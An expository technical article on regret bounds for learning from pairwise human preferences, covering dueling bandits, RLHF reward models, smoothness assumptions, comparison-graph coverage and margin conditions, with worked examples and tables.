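# Regret in learning from pairwise preferences: reward smoothness and reward gaps between actions

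## What does a learner get from comparisons, and what is regret?

In preference learning, a machine learning system, called the learner, tries to find the best option from many human judgements about which of two options is better. It never sees a score for either option. Regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the option the learner chose, averaged or added up over many choices. Theorists prove upper limits on regret, and each proof needs some assumption about the hidden values behind people's judgements. Some assume that value changes smoothly between similar options, while others assume that the best option is worth clearly more than the rest.

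Comparisons are useful when people cannot easily score what they like. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) gives taste as an example, because an absolute score for flavour is hard to obtain but "A tastes better than B" is a reliable judgement. A search engine can collect comparisons without asking users by mixing the results of two ranking methods into one list. Each user's clicks then indicate which method that user prefers.

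The best-known use today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on high-quality examples. The tuned model then writes pairs of answers to each prompt, human labellers mark the answer they prefer, and the engineers fit a reward model (a network that outputs a score for any answer) to those labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, a labeller ranked K responses to a prompt, and the training algorithm split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).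 In preference-based reinforcement learning, for instance in games and robotics, a person often compares two longer stretches of behaviour, called trajectories (sequences of states), and picks the better one.

### From rewards to choices

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old, and there are four candidate responses. Response A is clear and correct, B is almost as good, C is correct but dull, and D is wrong. The prompt is the state s and each response is an action a. The labellers' picks depend on an underlying reward r*(s, a), a number for how good the response is. In this example, the rewards are 2 for A, 1.9 for B, 1 for C and −3 for D. The reward gap of an action is the best action's reward minus its own, so B has a gap of 0.1, C a gap of 1 and D a gap of 5. The reward gap of a state is the gap between its best and second-best actions, here 0.1.

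The learner never sees these numbers. It sees picks, and a link function σ connects the two:

P(a preferred to b in state s) = σ(r*(s, a) − r*(s, b)).

The link function σ is increasing and equals one half at zero, so the better response wins more than half the time and equally good responses each win half the time. In the Bradley-Terry model (1952), σ is the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Each response's probability of winning is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for C, A beats C with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.731.

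In Thurstone's 1927 model, each option's appeal on a given occasion is its reward plus normally distributed noise, and the person picks whichever option appeals more at that moment. Yue and colleagues give each option noise of variance 1, so the difference has variance 2 and A beats C with probability 0.760. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, apply the standard normal distribution function directly to the reward difference, which gives 0.841. The two versions differ only in the unit of reward. Luo and colleagues also allow for models with ties. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses. All of these models assume that a reward exists, and that assumption fails for a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

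### What the picks determine

Adding 10 to all four rewards changes none of the differences between them, so every winning probability stays the same and no number of comparisons could reveal the change. The constant may also differ from prompt to prompt, as long as labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and show that equivalent rewards give identical preferences. Luo and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adopting the convention that the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the example, this means subtracting 0.475 from each of the original rewards.

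The convention does no harm when the aim is to choose well, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all four responses still leaves A with the highest. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity in the learned reward is harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the application. Comparisons of trajectories also meet this condition. The analysis in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) assumes logistic choices between state sequences. The choice probabilities then determine the total return of each sequence up to one additive constant shared by all sequences. The best policy depends only on those returns, so it doesn't matter if the rewards of single steps remain undetermined.

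Learning from comparisons does make other aims harder to meet. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) consider a system that must never perform far worse than a trusted older one while it learns. Safety tests for ordinary bandits use a running total of reward, but comparisons alone can leave the level of that total uncertain, however many the learner collects. Deb and colleagues instead score each item by its probability of beating the best item on offer, which depends only on differences in reward.

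A learner can recover the size of a reward difference from comparisons, but not the level of the rewards. Under the logistic link, the reward difference equals the logarithm of the odds of winning. If A beats C in 731 comparisons out of 1,000, the estimated difference is log(731/269), which is almost exactly 1. This works because people's answers vary. If a labeller always picked the better response, the learner could recover the order of the four responses but not the distances between them.

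### Regret offline and online

In offline learning somebody has already collected the data. Each record holds a state drawn from some distribution ρ, two actions and a label for the preferred one. The learner fits an estimate of the reward, usually by maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the reward function under which the recorded labels were most probable. It can then return a greedy policy, a rule that takes the action with the highest estimated reward in each state. Zhu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues judge the returned policy by its simple regret:

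simple regret = average over s from ρ of [ r*(s, best action) − r*(s, chosen action) ].

Regret here depends on the estimated rewards only through the response the learner chooses. Suppose the learner estimates the rewards of the four responses as 9, 4, 0 and −1. These estimates are far off, but the regret on this prompt is zero because A still ranks first. Estimates of 1.94, 1.96, 1 and −3 are nearly correct, but they rank the second response first, so the regret is 0.1.

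In online learning the learner picks the pairs itself. In each round it receives a state, shows two actions to a user and observes which one the user prefers. The literature calls this a dueling bandit, after the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. The user lives with whatever the learner shows, so both actions count towards the loss. Over T rounds the cumulative regret is

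R(T) = sum over t of [ r*(s_t, best action) − ½ (r*(s_t, a_t) + r*(s_t, b_t)) ],

where a_t and b_t are the two actions in round t. Showing B with C costs 0.55. Showing A with D costs 2.5. Only A paired with itself costs nothing, and that comparison is a fair coin flip from which the learner gains no information.

An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot just count a win as its payoff, because it would settle on the pair with the most predictable winner, as Saha (2021) points out in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*. In the example, that pair is A and D, and the learner would keep losing 2.5 every round.

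Some authors use a milder measure, weak regret, which counts only the loss from the better of the two actions. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) argues that a user who sees two options can take the better one, so comparing A with D would add no regret. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, note that weak regret never exceeds average regret, so an upper bound on the average also applies to weak regret. Definitions of "strong regret" vary. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* uses the average of the two losses, while Yue and colleagues use their sum. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, reserve the term for the loss from the worse action.

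Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs to identify a best, or nearly best, action with a stated confidence. Every comparison counts equally towards it, whereas regret depends on how poor the compared actions are. Comparing A with B adds only 0.05 to regret per round, but the learner needs many rounds to tell them apart. Yue and colleagues show that this number grows like 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the amount by which the better option's chance of winning exceeds one half. The value of 1/ε² is about 1,600 for A against B and about 4 for A against D.

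A simple online strategy, explore-then-exploit, connects the two quantities. The learner compares actions until it is confident which is best, then compares that action with itself for the rest of the T rounds. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain why an error probability of 1/T is low enough. Choosing the wrong action adds regret at most proportional to T, so the expected regret from this error is at most a constant. If the regret in each round is at most 1, then, in expectation, the cumulative regret is at most the number of exploratory comparisons plus that constant.

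### Reward gaps and preference gaps

Yue and colleagues measured regret by the share of users who would have preferred the best option to the ones on display, rather than by reward, because nobody can observe a user's satisfaction directly. This share is the basis for the preference gap, which is the probability that the best action wins a comparison with a given action, minus one half. The gap is the ε of the last calculation when one of the two options is the best. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, likewise define cumulative regret by averaging the preference gaps of the two actions shown. Regret measured in reward and regret measured in preference gaps are hard to compare without a conversion, which takes only a few lines for the logistic link.

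Let Δ be the reward gap of some action and let B be the largest reward difference that can occur. Because σ(0) = ½, the preference gap is σ(Δ) − σ(0). By the mean value theorem this equals Δ times the slope of σ at some point between 0 and Δ. The slope of the logistic function at u is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), a product of two numbers that add up to one. Such a product is at most ¼, and it reaches ¼ at u = 0. It shrinks as u moves away from zero, so its smallest value up to B is κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)), the minimum link slope. Hence

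κΔ ≤ preference gap ≤ Δ/4.

With B = 5, as in the example, κ is about 0.0066 and the bounds come out as follows.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability that the best action wins | Preference gap | Lower bound κΔ | Upper bound Δ/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.0007 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 0.033 | 1.25 |

The upper bound is almost exact for small reward gaps but useless for a gap of 5, since no preference gap can exceed one half. The lower bound is loose throughout, but it can be improved. The logistic function is concave above zero, so between 0 and B it lies above the straight line that joins its values at those two points. For B = 5, that line gives a preference gap of at least 0.099Δ, about fifteen times the bound from the minimum slope.

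Summing the inequality over both actions and all rounds shows that regret in preference units is between κ times and ¼ times regret in reward units. Averaging over states gives the same relation for simple regret. Saha proves a version for scores between 0 and 1, with constants 1/(4e) and ½. A bound that grows like √T in one unit therefore grows like √T in the other. But κ, the minimum slope of the link function, can be very small. Ben Yahmed and colleagues calculate that its inverse (which they call κ) exceeds 22,000 once rewards range from −5 to 5. A link function that flat can slow learning.

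The two units can also rank learners differently, even when they agree up to constants. For example, one learner errs once, picking D, and another errs three times, picking C each time. The first loses more reward (5 versus 3), but the second loses more in preference units (0.69 versus 0.49), because the best action's probability of beating D is already close to 1 and would barely rise if D were worse.

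### Smoothness and gaps in plain words

Suppose the learner has thousands of comparisons on the tides prompt and none on a prompt that asks why the moon changes shape. Under a smoothness assumption, similar prompts with similar responses have similar rewards, so the comparisons about tides help the learner with the moon prompt. They would not help if the rewards of different prompts were unrelated. For language models, similarity is usually defined by a network's internal representation. Zhu and colleagues describe each prompt and response by a fixed list of features, such as the output of a pre-trained model with its last layer removed, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. This is a strong form of smoothness, because a few weights determine the reward for every prompt and response.

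A gap assumption helps later, when the learner uses its estimated rewards to choose a response. If the best response leads by Δ and every estimated reward is off by less than Δ/2, the best response still has the highest estimate, so the greedy policy picks it. In the example, the lead would be 1 without response B, and errors below 0.5 would not change the choice. With B, the lead is only 0.1, so errors just above 0.05 can make the learner choose B, which loses 0.1 in reward. A smaller gap therefore makes the best response harder to identify but reduces the loss from choosing the second-best one.

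Smoothness affects how quickly the estimate improves with more data, while the gap affects how accurate the estimate has to be. A gap alone doesn't let the learner form an estimate for a prompt it has never seen. Luo and colleagues observe that analyses of pairwise comparisons typically rely on smoothness and often overlook the differences in reward between actions. They argue that clear human preferences, which imply large gaps, partly explain why RLHF performs well with relatively few comparisons.

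## How does a smooth reward lead to a regret bound from a fixed dataset?

Deriving a regret bound from a fixed dataset takes three steps. First, maximum likelihood estimates a reward r̂ from the comparisons. Second, a statistical argument bounds the distance between r̂ and the true reward r*. Third, a short calculation converts that bound into a bound on regret. Smoothness matters only in the second step. The third step works for any reward, so it is a good place to start.

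### From reward error to regret

Fix a state and let e(a) = r̂(a) − r*(a) be the error on action a. Write a* for the best action and â for the action with the highest estimate, which the greedy policy takes. Then

r*(a*) − r*(â) = [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + e(â) − e(a*).

The bracket cannot be positive, because â has the highest estimate. The regret in this state is therefore at most |e(â)| + |e(a*)|, which is at most twice the largest error on any action. For the tides responses, the largest error in the estimates 1.94, 1.96, 1 and −3 is 0.06, so the bound is 0.12, and the actual regret is 0.1.

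Simple regret averages over states. The average of a quantity never exceeds the square root of the average of its square, which gives

simple regret ≤ 2 × root-mean-square error,

where the error in each state is the largest one on any action. Luo and colleagues instead add up the squared errors of all actions in a state before averaging over states. That sum is at least as large as the largest squared error, so the inequality also holds for their measure, which the rest of this section calls the squared error.

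The regret depends only on e(â) − e(a*), the error in one reward difference. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the inequality in this form to bound the regret on the worst prompt instead of the average one. The inequality can be very loose. The estimates of 9, 4, 0 and −1 in the tides example cause no regret, despite errors of up to 7.

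### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues assume the simplest smooth reward, a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights θ*. For comparison i, let x_i be the features of one response minus those of the other. The probability of each label depends only on θ*·x_i, so maximum likelihood is logistic regression on these differences.

Let Δ be the error in the estimated weights, and let E be the root-mean-square of Δ·x_i over the n recorded pairs. E is then the typical error in the estimated reward difference between two responses that a labeller compared. The proof weighs two effects against each other. Moving the weights away from θ* by Δ lowers the average log-likelihood by at least κE², where κ is the minimum link slope, because the log-likelihood is curved. Chance patterns in the labels can raise it again, but by no more than about √(d/n) times E. The maximum likelihood estimate fits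 the data at least as well as θ* does, so κE² cannot exceed the chance gain. Dividing both sides by E gives

E ≤ (C/κ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. The squared error on the recorded pairs thus falls like 1/n. A later section takes up the factor 1/κ.

This bound applies only to reward differences like those in the data, while regret depends on the difference between the best action and the chosen one. The error on that difference depends on how well the data cover it. Suppose that only 1% of comparisons involve responses that differ in whether they use an analogy, and those responses differ in nothing else. An error in that feature's weight contributes only 1% of its square to E², so the weight can be wrong by as much as 10E. In general, the error on a feature difference v is at most E times a coverage factor, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the average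 of x_i x_iᵀ over the data. The factor is large if v points in a direction that few comparisons measure.

### Why the greedy policy can fail

Zhu and colleagues construct a small problem in which poor coverage makes the greedy policy fail. Only two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
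| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The dataset holds n − 1 comparisons of action 1 with action 2 and a single comparison of action 2 with action 3. The many comparisons give an accurate estimate of the second weight, but the estimate of the first weight depends on one label. Action 2 wins that one comparison with probability 0.269, even though its reward is lower by 1. When it wins, the estimated first weight is typically positive, so the greedy policy takes action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in reward. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

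The calculation at the start of this section explains the failure. Regret depends on the errors for both a* and â, and the greedy policy favours actions whose rewards are overestimated. The estimate can easily be far too high for an action that labellers rarely saw.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. The learner keeps every set of weights that lies within the error bound around the estimate. It then values each policy at the lowest average reward that any of these weights would give it, and returns the policy with the highest such value. Write V for the true value of a policy and V_low for its pessimistic value, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the returned one. Then

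regret = [V(π*) − V_low(π*)] + [V_low(π*) − V_low(π̂)] + [V_low(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the true weights are among those the learner kept, since a pessimistic value cannot then exceed the true one. What remains is the uncertainty about the best policy alone. The regret is therefore at most a constant times

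(1/κ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × the coverage factor of the best policy,

apart from a small regularisation term. In the example, action 4 differs from action 3 only in the well-measured feature, and the regret of the pessimistic learner falls like 1/√n. Bad actions need no coverage, because the learner avoids whatever it knows little about.

The coverage factor depends on a baseline for the best policy's features, because comparisons measure only differences between features. A poor baseline can make the factor infinite even when the data are adequate. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

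They also prove that if the coverage factor can be as large as Λ, then for large enough n every learner has regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some linear problem. The n^(−1/2) rate is therefore the best possible for linear rewards in the worst case. The same rate holds when rankings are split into pairs, as in InstructGPT, although using the likelihood of the whole ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance in large samples.

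This exact form of pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach from linear rewards to general classes of functions and to comparisons of trajectories. The learner again fits the reward by maximum likelihood, then plans for the worst reward in a confidence set around the estimate. It needs only polynomially many comparisons if the data cover the policy it is meant to match, and the paper's lower bounds show that some such coverage is necessary.

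### Hölder rewards and neural networks

A linear reward is a strong assumption. Zhu and colleagues try to relax it, but when the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, their error bound contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. Bounding the error of the reward function rather than of its parameters avoids this problem.

Hölder smoothness makes this possible without a formula for the reward. A function with smoothness β = 1 has roughly a bounded slope, and one with β = 2 also has bounded second derivatives. To see what this is worth, divide a d-dimensional cube of states into small cubes of side h and fit a simple polynomial in each. Smoothness keeps the squared error of the best such fit to about h^(2β). There are h^(−d) small cubes, so each contains about N·h^d of the N comparisons, and noise adds a squared error of about 1/(N·h^d). The two contributions are equal at h = N^(−1/(d+2β)),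 where both are

N^(−2β/(d+2β)).

This rate is the usual nonparametric benchmark. Stone proved in 1982 that it is the best possible for ordinary regression, in which the learner sees noisy values of the function. Learning is faster for smoother functions and slower in higher dimensions.

Luo and colleagues study a neural network that learns such a reward from comparisons. They assume a finite set of actions and states distributed over a d-dimensional cube with a probability density. For each action, the reward is a bounded Hölder function of the state. The link can be any of several standard models whose log-likelihood is concave in the reward difference. Bounded rewards keep preference probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the log-likelihood is ill-behaved. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also treats Hölder rewards, but handles that difficulty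 by assuming that labellers seldom compare responses with very different rewards.

Luo and colleagues start from the excess risk, the amount by which the expected log-likelihood of r̂ falls short of that of r*. It comes from approximation error, because no network of a given size matches r* exactly, and stochastic error, because r̂ is estimated from only N comparisons. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the stochastic error.

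The number of parameters grows with the square of a network's width but only in proportion to its depth, so Luo and colleagues keep the width independent of N and let the depth grow. Suppose that the depth is proportional to some number M. Up to logarithms, their approximation error is of order M^(−2β/d) and their stochastic error of order M/√N. The two balance at M = N^(d/(2d+4β)), which is close to √N when d is much larger than β. To get from excess risk to squared error, they divide by the curvature of the log-likelihood and by a measure of coverage. With high probability the result is

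squared error ≤ constant × N^(−β/(d+2β)),

apart from logarithms and a smaller term of order 1/√N. The constant grows with the dimension like d^(⌊β⌋+1), where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down.

### Why the rate is slower than the benchmark

The exponent is half that of the benchmark because of the method of proof. Luo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random terms strays from its expectation. They apply it to a finite collection of networks that contains a close match for every network of the given size. The resulting limit, M/√N, is the same for a network nearly equal to r* as for one far from it. But two nearly equal rewards assign nearly the same probability to every label, so the difference between their average log-likelihoods can fluctuate only slightly.

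The proof for linear rewards used this fact. The noise there shrank in proportion to E, so dividing by E gave a squared error of d/n instead of √(d/n). Statisticians call this kind of argument localised. For networks, localisation should replace M/√N with M²/N.

The bound on the approximation error could be tightened too. Luo and colleagues bound the loss in log-likelihood by a multiple of the distance between the best network and r*. But r* maximises the expected log-likelihood, so near r* the loss grows with the square of that distance. Using the square replaces M^(−2β/d) with M^(−4β/d). If both improvements hold, the balance occurs at the same M as before, and the squared error becomes N^(−2β/(d+2β)), the benchmark rate. The slow rate therefore probably reflects a weakness in the proof rather than how fast the network learns.

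Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) made one of the two improvements earlier, in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also fit a neural reward by maximum likelihood, and their squared error falls like N^(−β/(d+β)). This rate comes from balancing M²/N against M^(−2β/d), so it lies between Luo and colleagues' rate and the benchmark. Their data are richer than pairwise labels, because the person chooses among two options and a fixed third one whose reward is zero. The d in their rate is the dimension of a small set of hidden features on which the reward depends, and they suggest that a small d explains why modest preference datasets suffice for fine-tuning.

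*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a fully localised analysis of learning from pairs. For finite and linear classes of reward functions, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data. However, the learner receives numerical ratings and takes differences between them, and the paper does not cover Hölder classes. So neither paper establishes the benchmark for a Hölder reward observed only through pairwise labels.

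The exponents matter a lot in practice. The table is for β = 2 and d = 10, with logarithms omitted. Its last column is based on the inequality between regret and root-mean-square error, so halving the regret bound requires a quarter of the squared error.

| Result | Squared error | Data needed to halve the squared error | Data needed to halve the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, good coverage | N^(−1) | 2 times | 4 times |
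| Nonparametric benchmark | N^(−2/7) | 11.3 times | 128 times |
| Li and colleagues | N^(−1/6) | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| Luo and colleagues | N^(−1/7) | 128 times | 16,384 times |

Luo and colleagues' own regret bound is even weaker without an assumption about gaps. They convert error to regret by a different argument, which gives the cube root of the squared error instead of the square root in the inequality above. For β = 2 and d = 10, halving the cube-root bound would take about two million times as much data. Their argument becomes useful when there are gaps between actions' rewards, as the next section explains.

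### Which pairs the labellers compare

Luo and colleagues describe coverage with a graph. Each action is a point, and a line joins two actions if labellers compared them, with a weight equal to that pair's share of all comparisons. Let w_i be the error on action i. Because both the true and the estimated rewards sum to zero in each state, so do the errors. Comparisons limit the differences w_i − w_j for the pairs in the data, whereas the bound concerns the errors themselves. The conversion factor is

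λ₂ = the smallest value of [Σ share_ij · (w_i − w_j)²] / [Σ w_i²],

over all errors w that sum to zero and are not all zero. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The total squared error is at most 1/λ₂ times the average squared error on the recorded differences, so a small λ₂ means a weak bound.

In a complete graph, labellers compare every pair equally often. In a star graph, they compare every other action with one reference action. In a path graph, the actions form a row and labellers compare only neighbours, which for the tides responses would mean A with B, B with C, and C with D. The following values are for k actions when all lines have equal weight.

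| Graph | λ₂ | 1/λ₂ for 4 actions | 1/λ₂ for 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2/(k − 1) | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Star | 1/(k − 1) | 3 | 19 |
| Path | 2(1 − cos(π/k))/(k − 1) | 5.1 | 772 |

A path performs poorly because the learner has to estimate the difference between its two ends by adding up all the differences in between, so the errors accumulate. In a star, any two actions are at most two steps apart. Its λ₂ is only about half that of the complete graph, but it uses far fewer distinct pairs. For large k, λ₂ is of order 1/k for the complete and star graphs but 1/k³ for the path.

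A graph can also fail because one link has too few comparisons. In an example by Luo and colleagues, labellers compare actions 1 and 2 many times, and actions 2 and 3 equally often, but compare actions 3 and 4 only once. Then 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, which outweighs the benefit of the extra data. This resembles the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, in which the outcome depended on a single label.

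The graph pools comparisons from all states, and the proof uses the same shares in every state. Suppose labellers compare A with B and C with D on science prompts, but B with C on history prompts. The pooled graph is connected, even though no comparison on a science prompt links A or B to C or D. The guarantee makes most sense when the choice of pairs does not depend on the prompt. A finite list of actions is also an awkward model of a language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses. Even with a complete graph, 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to the number of actions. Features avoid this problem because comparing two responses gives information about every response that shares their features.

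### How network size affects regret in an experiment

Luo and colleagues tested the trade-off between approximation and stochastic error on simulated data. They drew states uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube and gave each state two actions with opposite rewards, which followed a sine wave between −2 and 2. Labels came from either the Bradley-Terry or the Thurstone model. They trained networks on 2¹⁴ comparisons, with widths from 2² to 2¹² and depths from 3 to 13, and repeated each configuration 50 times.

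Regret fell as the networks became wider and deeper, then rose once they were too large for the data. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern. A broad range of sizes came close to the lowest regret, so an engineer could choose a reasonable network without knowing β.

These results support the trade-off but not the rate, because the number of training comparisons never varied. The experiment also does not test coverage, because with only two actions the comparison graph has a single edge. The networks were also far smaller than those in the theorem, which prescribes a width of 1,026,000 and a depth of 48,384 for β = 2, d = 10 and 2¹⁴ comparisons. The explicit factors in its error bound then multiply to more than a million, before including an unspecified constant, although the rewards never exceed 2 in absolute value. At this sample size the theorem does not usefully limit the error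 and only describes how the bound shrinks as data accumulate.

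## How does a gap between actions improve the bound?

An error in an estimated reward causes regret only if it changes which action the learner chooses. The inequality between regret and root-mean-square error counts the full error in every state, whether or not the choice changes. Suppose that each prompt has two candidate responses, that the reward gaps range evenly from 0 to 2, and that every estimated reward difference is off by 0.1 in favour of the worse response. The inequality then gives a regret bound of 0.1. But the learner chooses wrongly only on prompts with a gap below 0.1, which make up 5% of all prompts. The average regret on those prompts is 0.05, so the overall regret is 0.0025. Halving the error would divide the regret by four, because mistakes would be half as common and each would lose half as much reward on average.

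### The margin condition

How far regret falls below the error depends on how many states are close calls. The margin condition limits their share. It holds with exponent a if there is a constant C such that, for every t > 0,

share of states with a reward gap of at most t ≤ C·t^a.

When a = 0, the condition rules out nothing. When a = 1, as in the example above, dividing t by ten divides the permitted share by ten, and when a = 2, it divides the share by a hundred. If every gap is at least some g > 0, the condition holds for every a, with C = g^(−a).

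The condition comes from classification theory, where it is often named after Alexandre Tsybakov, who studied it in a 2004 paper. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) states it for two classes, as a bound on the share of cases for which the probability of class 1 lies within t of one half. A learner that compares the same two actions in every state faces the same problem. The state is the case, the winning action is the class, and the distance from one half is the preference gap. A classifier's excess error rate is then twice the regret in preference units, so classification results carry over directly when there are only two actions.

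Audibert and Tsybakov do not count exact ties as difficult cases, since either choice is then correct. The same exception makes sense for preferences. When several responses to a prompt tie for best, the prompt's difficulty depends on the reward gap between them and the next best response.

Luo and colleagues place the condition on winning probabilities instead of rewards. They assume that at most a share C·t^a of states have a preference gap of t or less between the best action and any alternative, with a = α/(1−α). Under the logistic link, a state with a reward gap of at most t has a preference gap of at most t/4, so the share of such states is at most C·(t/4)^a. If the assumption holds for each alternative separately, summing over the k − 1 alternatives multiplies the constant by k − 1 and doesn't change the exponent. The exponent is the same for rewards and winning probabilities because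 the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, where small gaps lie.

They justify this choice by arguing that winning probabilities can be estimated from data, whereas nobody observes the reward. This makes the condition easier to check, but only for moderate gaps. Telling A from B in the tides example already takes about 1,600 comparisons, and the condition covers gaps of every size down to zero.

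Luo and colleagues give an example with two actions in which the better one's winning probability is equally likely to be anywhere between ½ and 1. The share of states with a preference gap of at most t is then 2t, so a = 1 and α = ½. This is a natural reference value because it describes problems in which small preference gaps are as common as large ones.

The parameter α also has a meaning of its own, because it links regret to the share of wrong choices. Suppose the learner chooses wrongly in a share w of states. At most C·t^a of all states have a gap of t or less, and every other mistake costs more than t, so

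regret ≥ t·(w − C·t^a).

Choosing t so that C·t^a equals w/2 shows that w is at most a constant times regret^α. With α = ½, a hundredfold drop in regret lowers the bound on wrong choices tenfold. Without a margin condition, low regret doesn't guarantee few wrong choices, because a learner could choose wrongly almost everywhere and still have almost no regret.

### Splitting the states at a threshold

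Let Q be the squared error from the previous section, summed over actions. In each state s, let m(s) = |e(â)| + |e(a*)| be the combined error on the chosen action â and the best action a*. The loss in a state is at most m(s), and a mistake loses at least the gap, so a mistake can happen only where m(s) is at least as large as the gap. The average of m(s)² over states is at most 2Q.

Luo and colleagues pick a threshold η and apply the margin condition only to "close" states, where the gap is at most η. With two actions, a mistake in a close state loses at most η in reward. The share of states that are close is at most C·η^a, so they contribute at most C·η^(1+a) to the regret.

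In the remaining, clear states a mistake requires m(s) > η. Markov's inequality limits the share of states with such large errors to 2Q/η². The proof then charges each mistake the maximum reward, R. Together,

regret ≤ C·η^(1+a) + 2RQ/η².

A larger η raises the bound for close states and lowers it for clear ones. The two balance when η^(3+a) is proportional to Q, and the result is

regret ≤ constant × Q^((1+a)/(3+a)) = constant × Q^(1/(3−2α)).

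Without a margin condition a = 0, which gives the cube root of the squared error. As α approaches 1 the exponent approaches 1.

The bound for close states needs a small correction when there are more than two actions, because a learner can lose more than the gap. The tides prompt has a gap of only 0.1, but a learner that picks D loses 5. Luo and colleagues overlook this case. Correcting for it increases the constant in their bound but doesn't change the exponent, because a loss above η requires m(s) > η, and Markov's inequality limits the share of such states whether they are close or clear.

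### A sharper bound from the same split

These exponents are smaller than they need to be. The elementary inequality in the previous section bounds regret by a constant times √Q, an exponent of ½, without any margin condition. The published margin theorem's exponent, 1/(3−2α), exceeds ½ only if α is above ½. In the reference case of α = ½, the theorem therefore gives the same exponent as the elementary inequality.

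The proof gives a looser bound than necessary in the clear states because it replaces the actual loss with the maximum reward. A mistake can lose that much reward only if the error is equally large, and large errors are rare when Q is small. The loss is at most m(s), which is less than m(s)²/η wherever m(s) > η, so the clear states contribute at most 2Q/η instead of 2RQ/η².

For the close states the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound that works with any number of actions. It limits their contribution to the square root of their share times the average of m(s)², which is at most √(C·η^a · 2Q). Hence

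regret ≤ √(2CQ)·η^(a/2) + 2Q/η.

The two terms balance when η^(2+a) is proportional to Q, and then

regret ≤ constant × Q^((1+a)/(2+a)) = constant × Q^(1/(2−α)).

Audibert and Tsybakov proved this inequality for classification in 2007. With α = 0, it reduces to the square root. All of the improvement comes from the clear states, because with two actions, combining the older bound C·η^(1+a) for close states with 2Q/η for clear states gives the same exponent. If Q = 0.0001 and we ignore the constants, the cube root is 0.046 and the square root is 0.01. With α = ½, the published exponent gives 0.01 and the sharper one gives 0.002.

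No argument that uses only the squared error can improve this bound. For the prompts from the start of this section, whose gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 2, suppose the learner's errors are just large enough to reverse the order of the actions on every prompt with a gap below η and are zero on all others. The squared error Q is then proportional to η³ and the regret to η², so regret grows in proportion to Q^(2/3), the rate in the bound for α = ½.

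Actual estimators do not usually concentrate their errors on the close calls. When the errors were the same on every prompt, regret shrank like the square of the error, and therefore like Q itself. Audibert and Tsybakov take advantage of this with estimators whose error at any given point rarely exceeds its typical size by much. They sort the cases into layers, with gaps up to δ, from δ to 2δ, from 2δ to 4δ and so on. From one layer to the next, the cost of a mistake doubles and the permitted share of cases grows by a factor of 2^a. But the probability of a mistake falls so fast that the layers with larger gaps add only a constant factor. Setting δ to the typical error, N^(−β/(d+2β)), gives

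regret ≤ constant × N^(−β(1+a)/(d+2β)).

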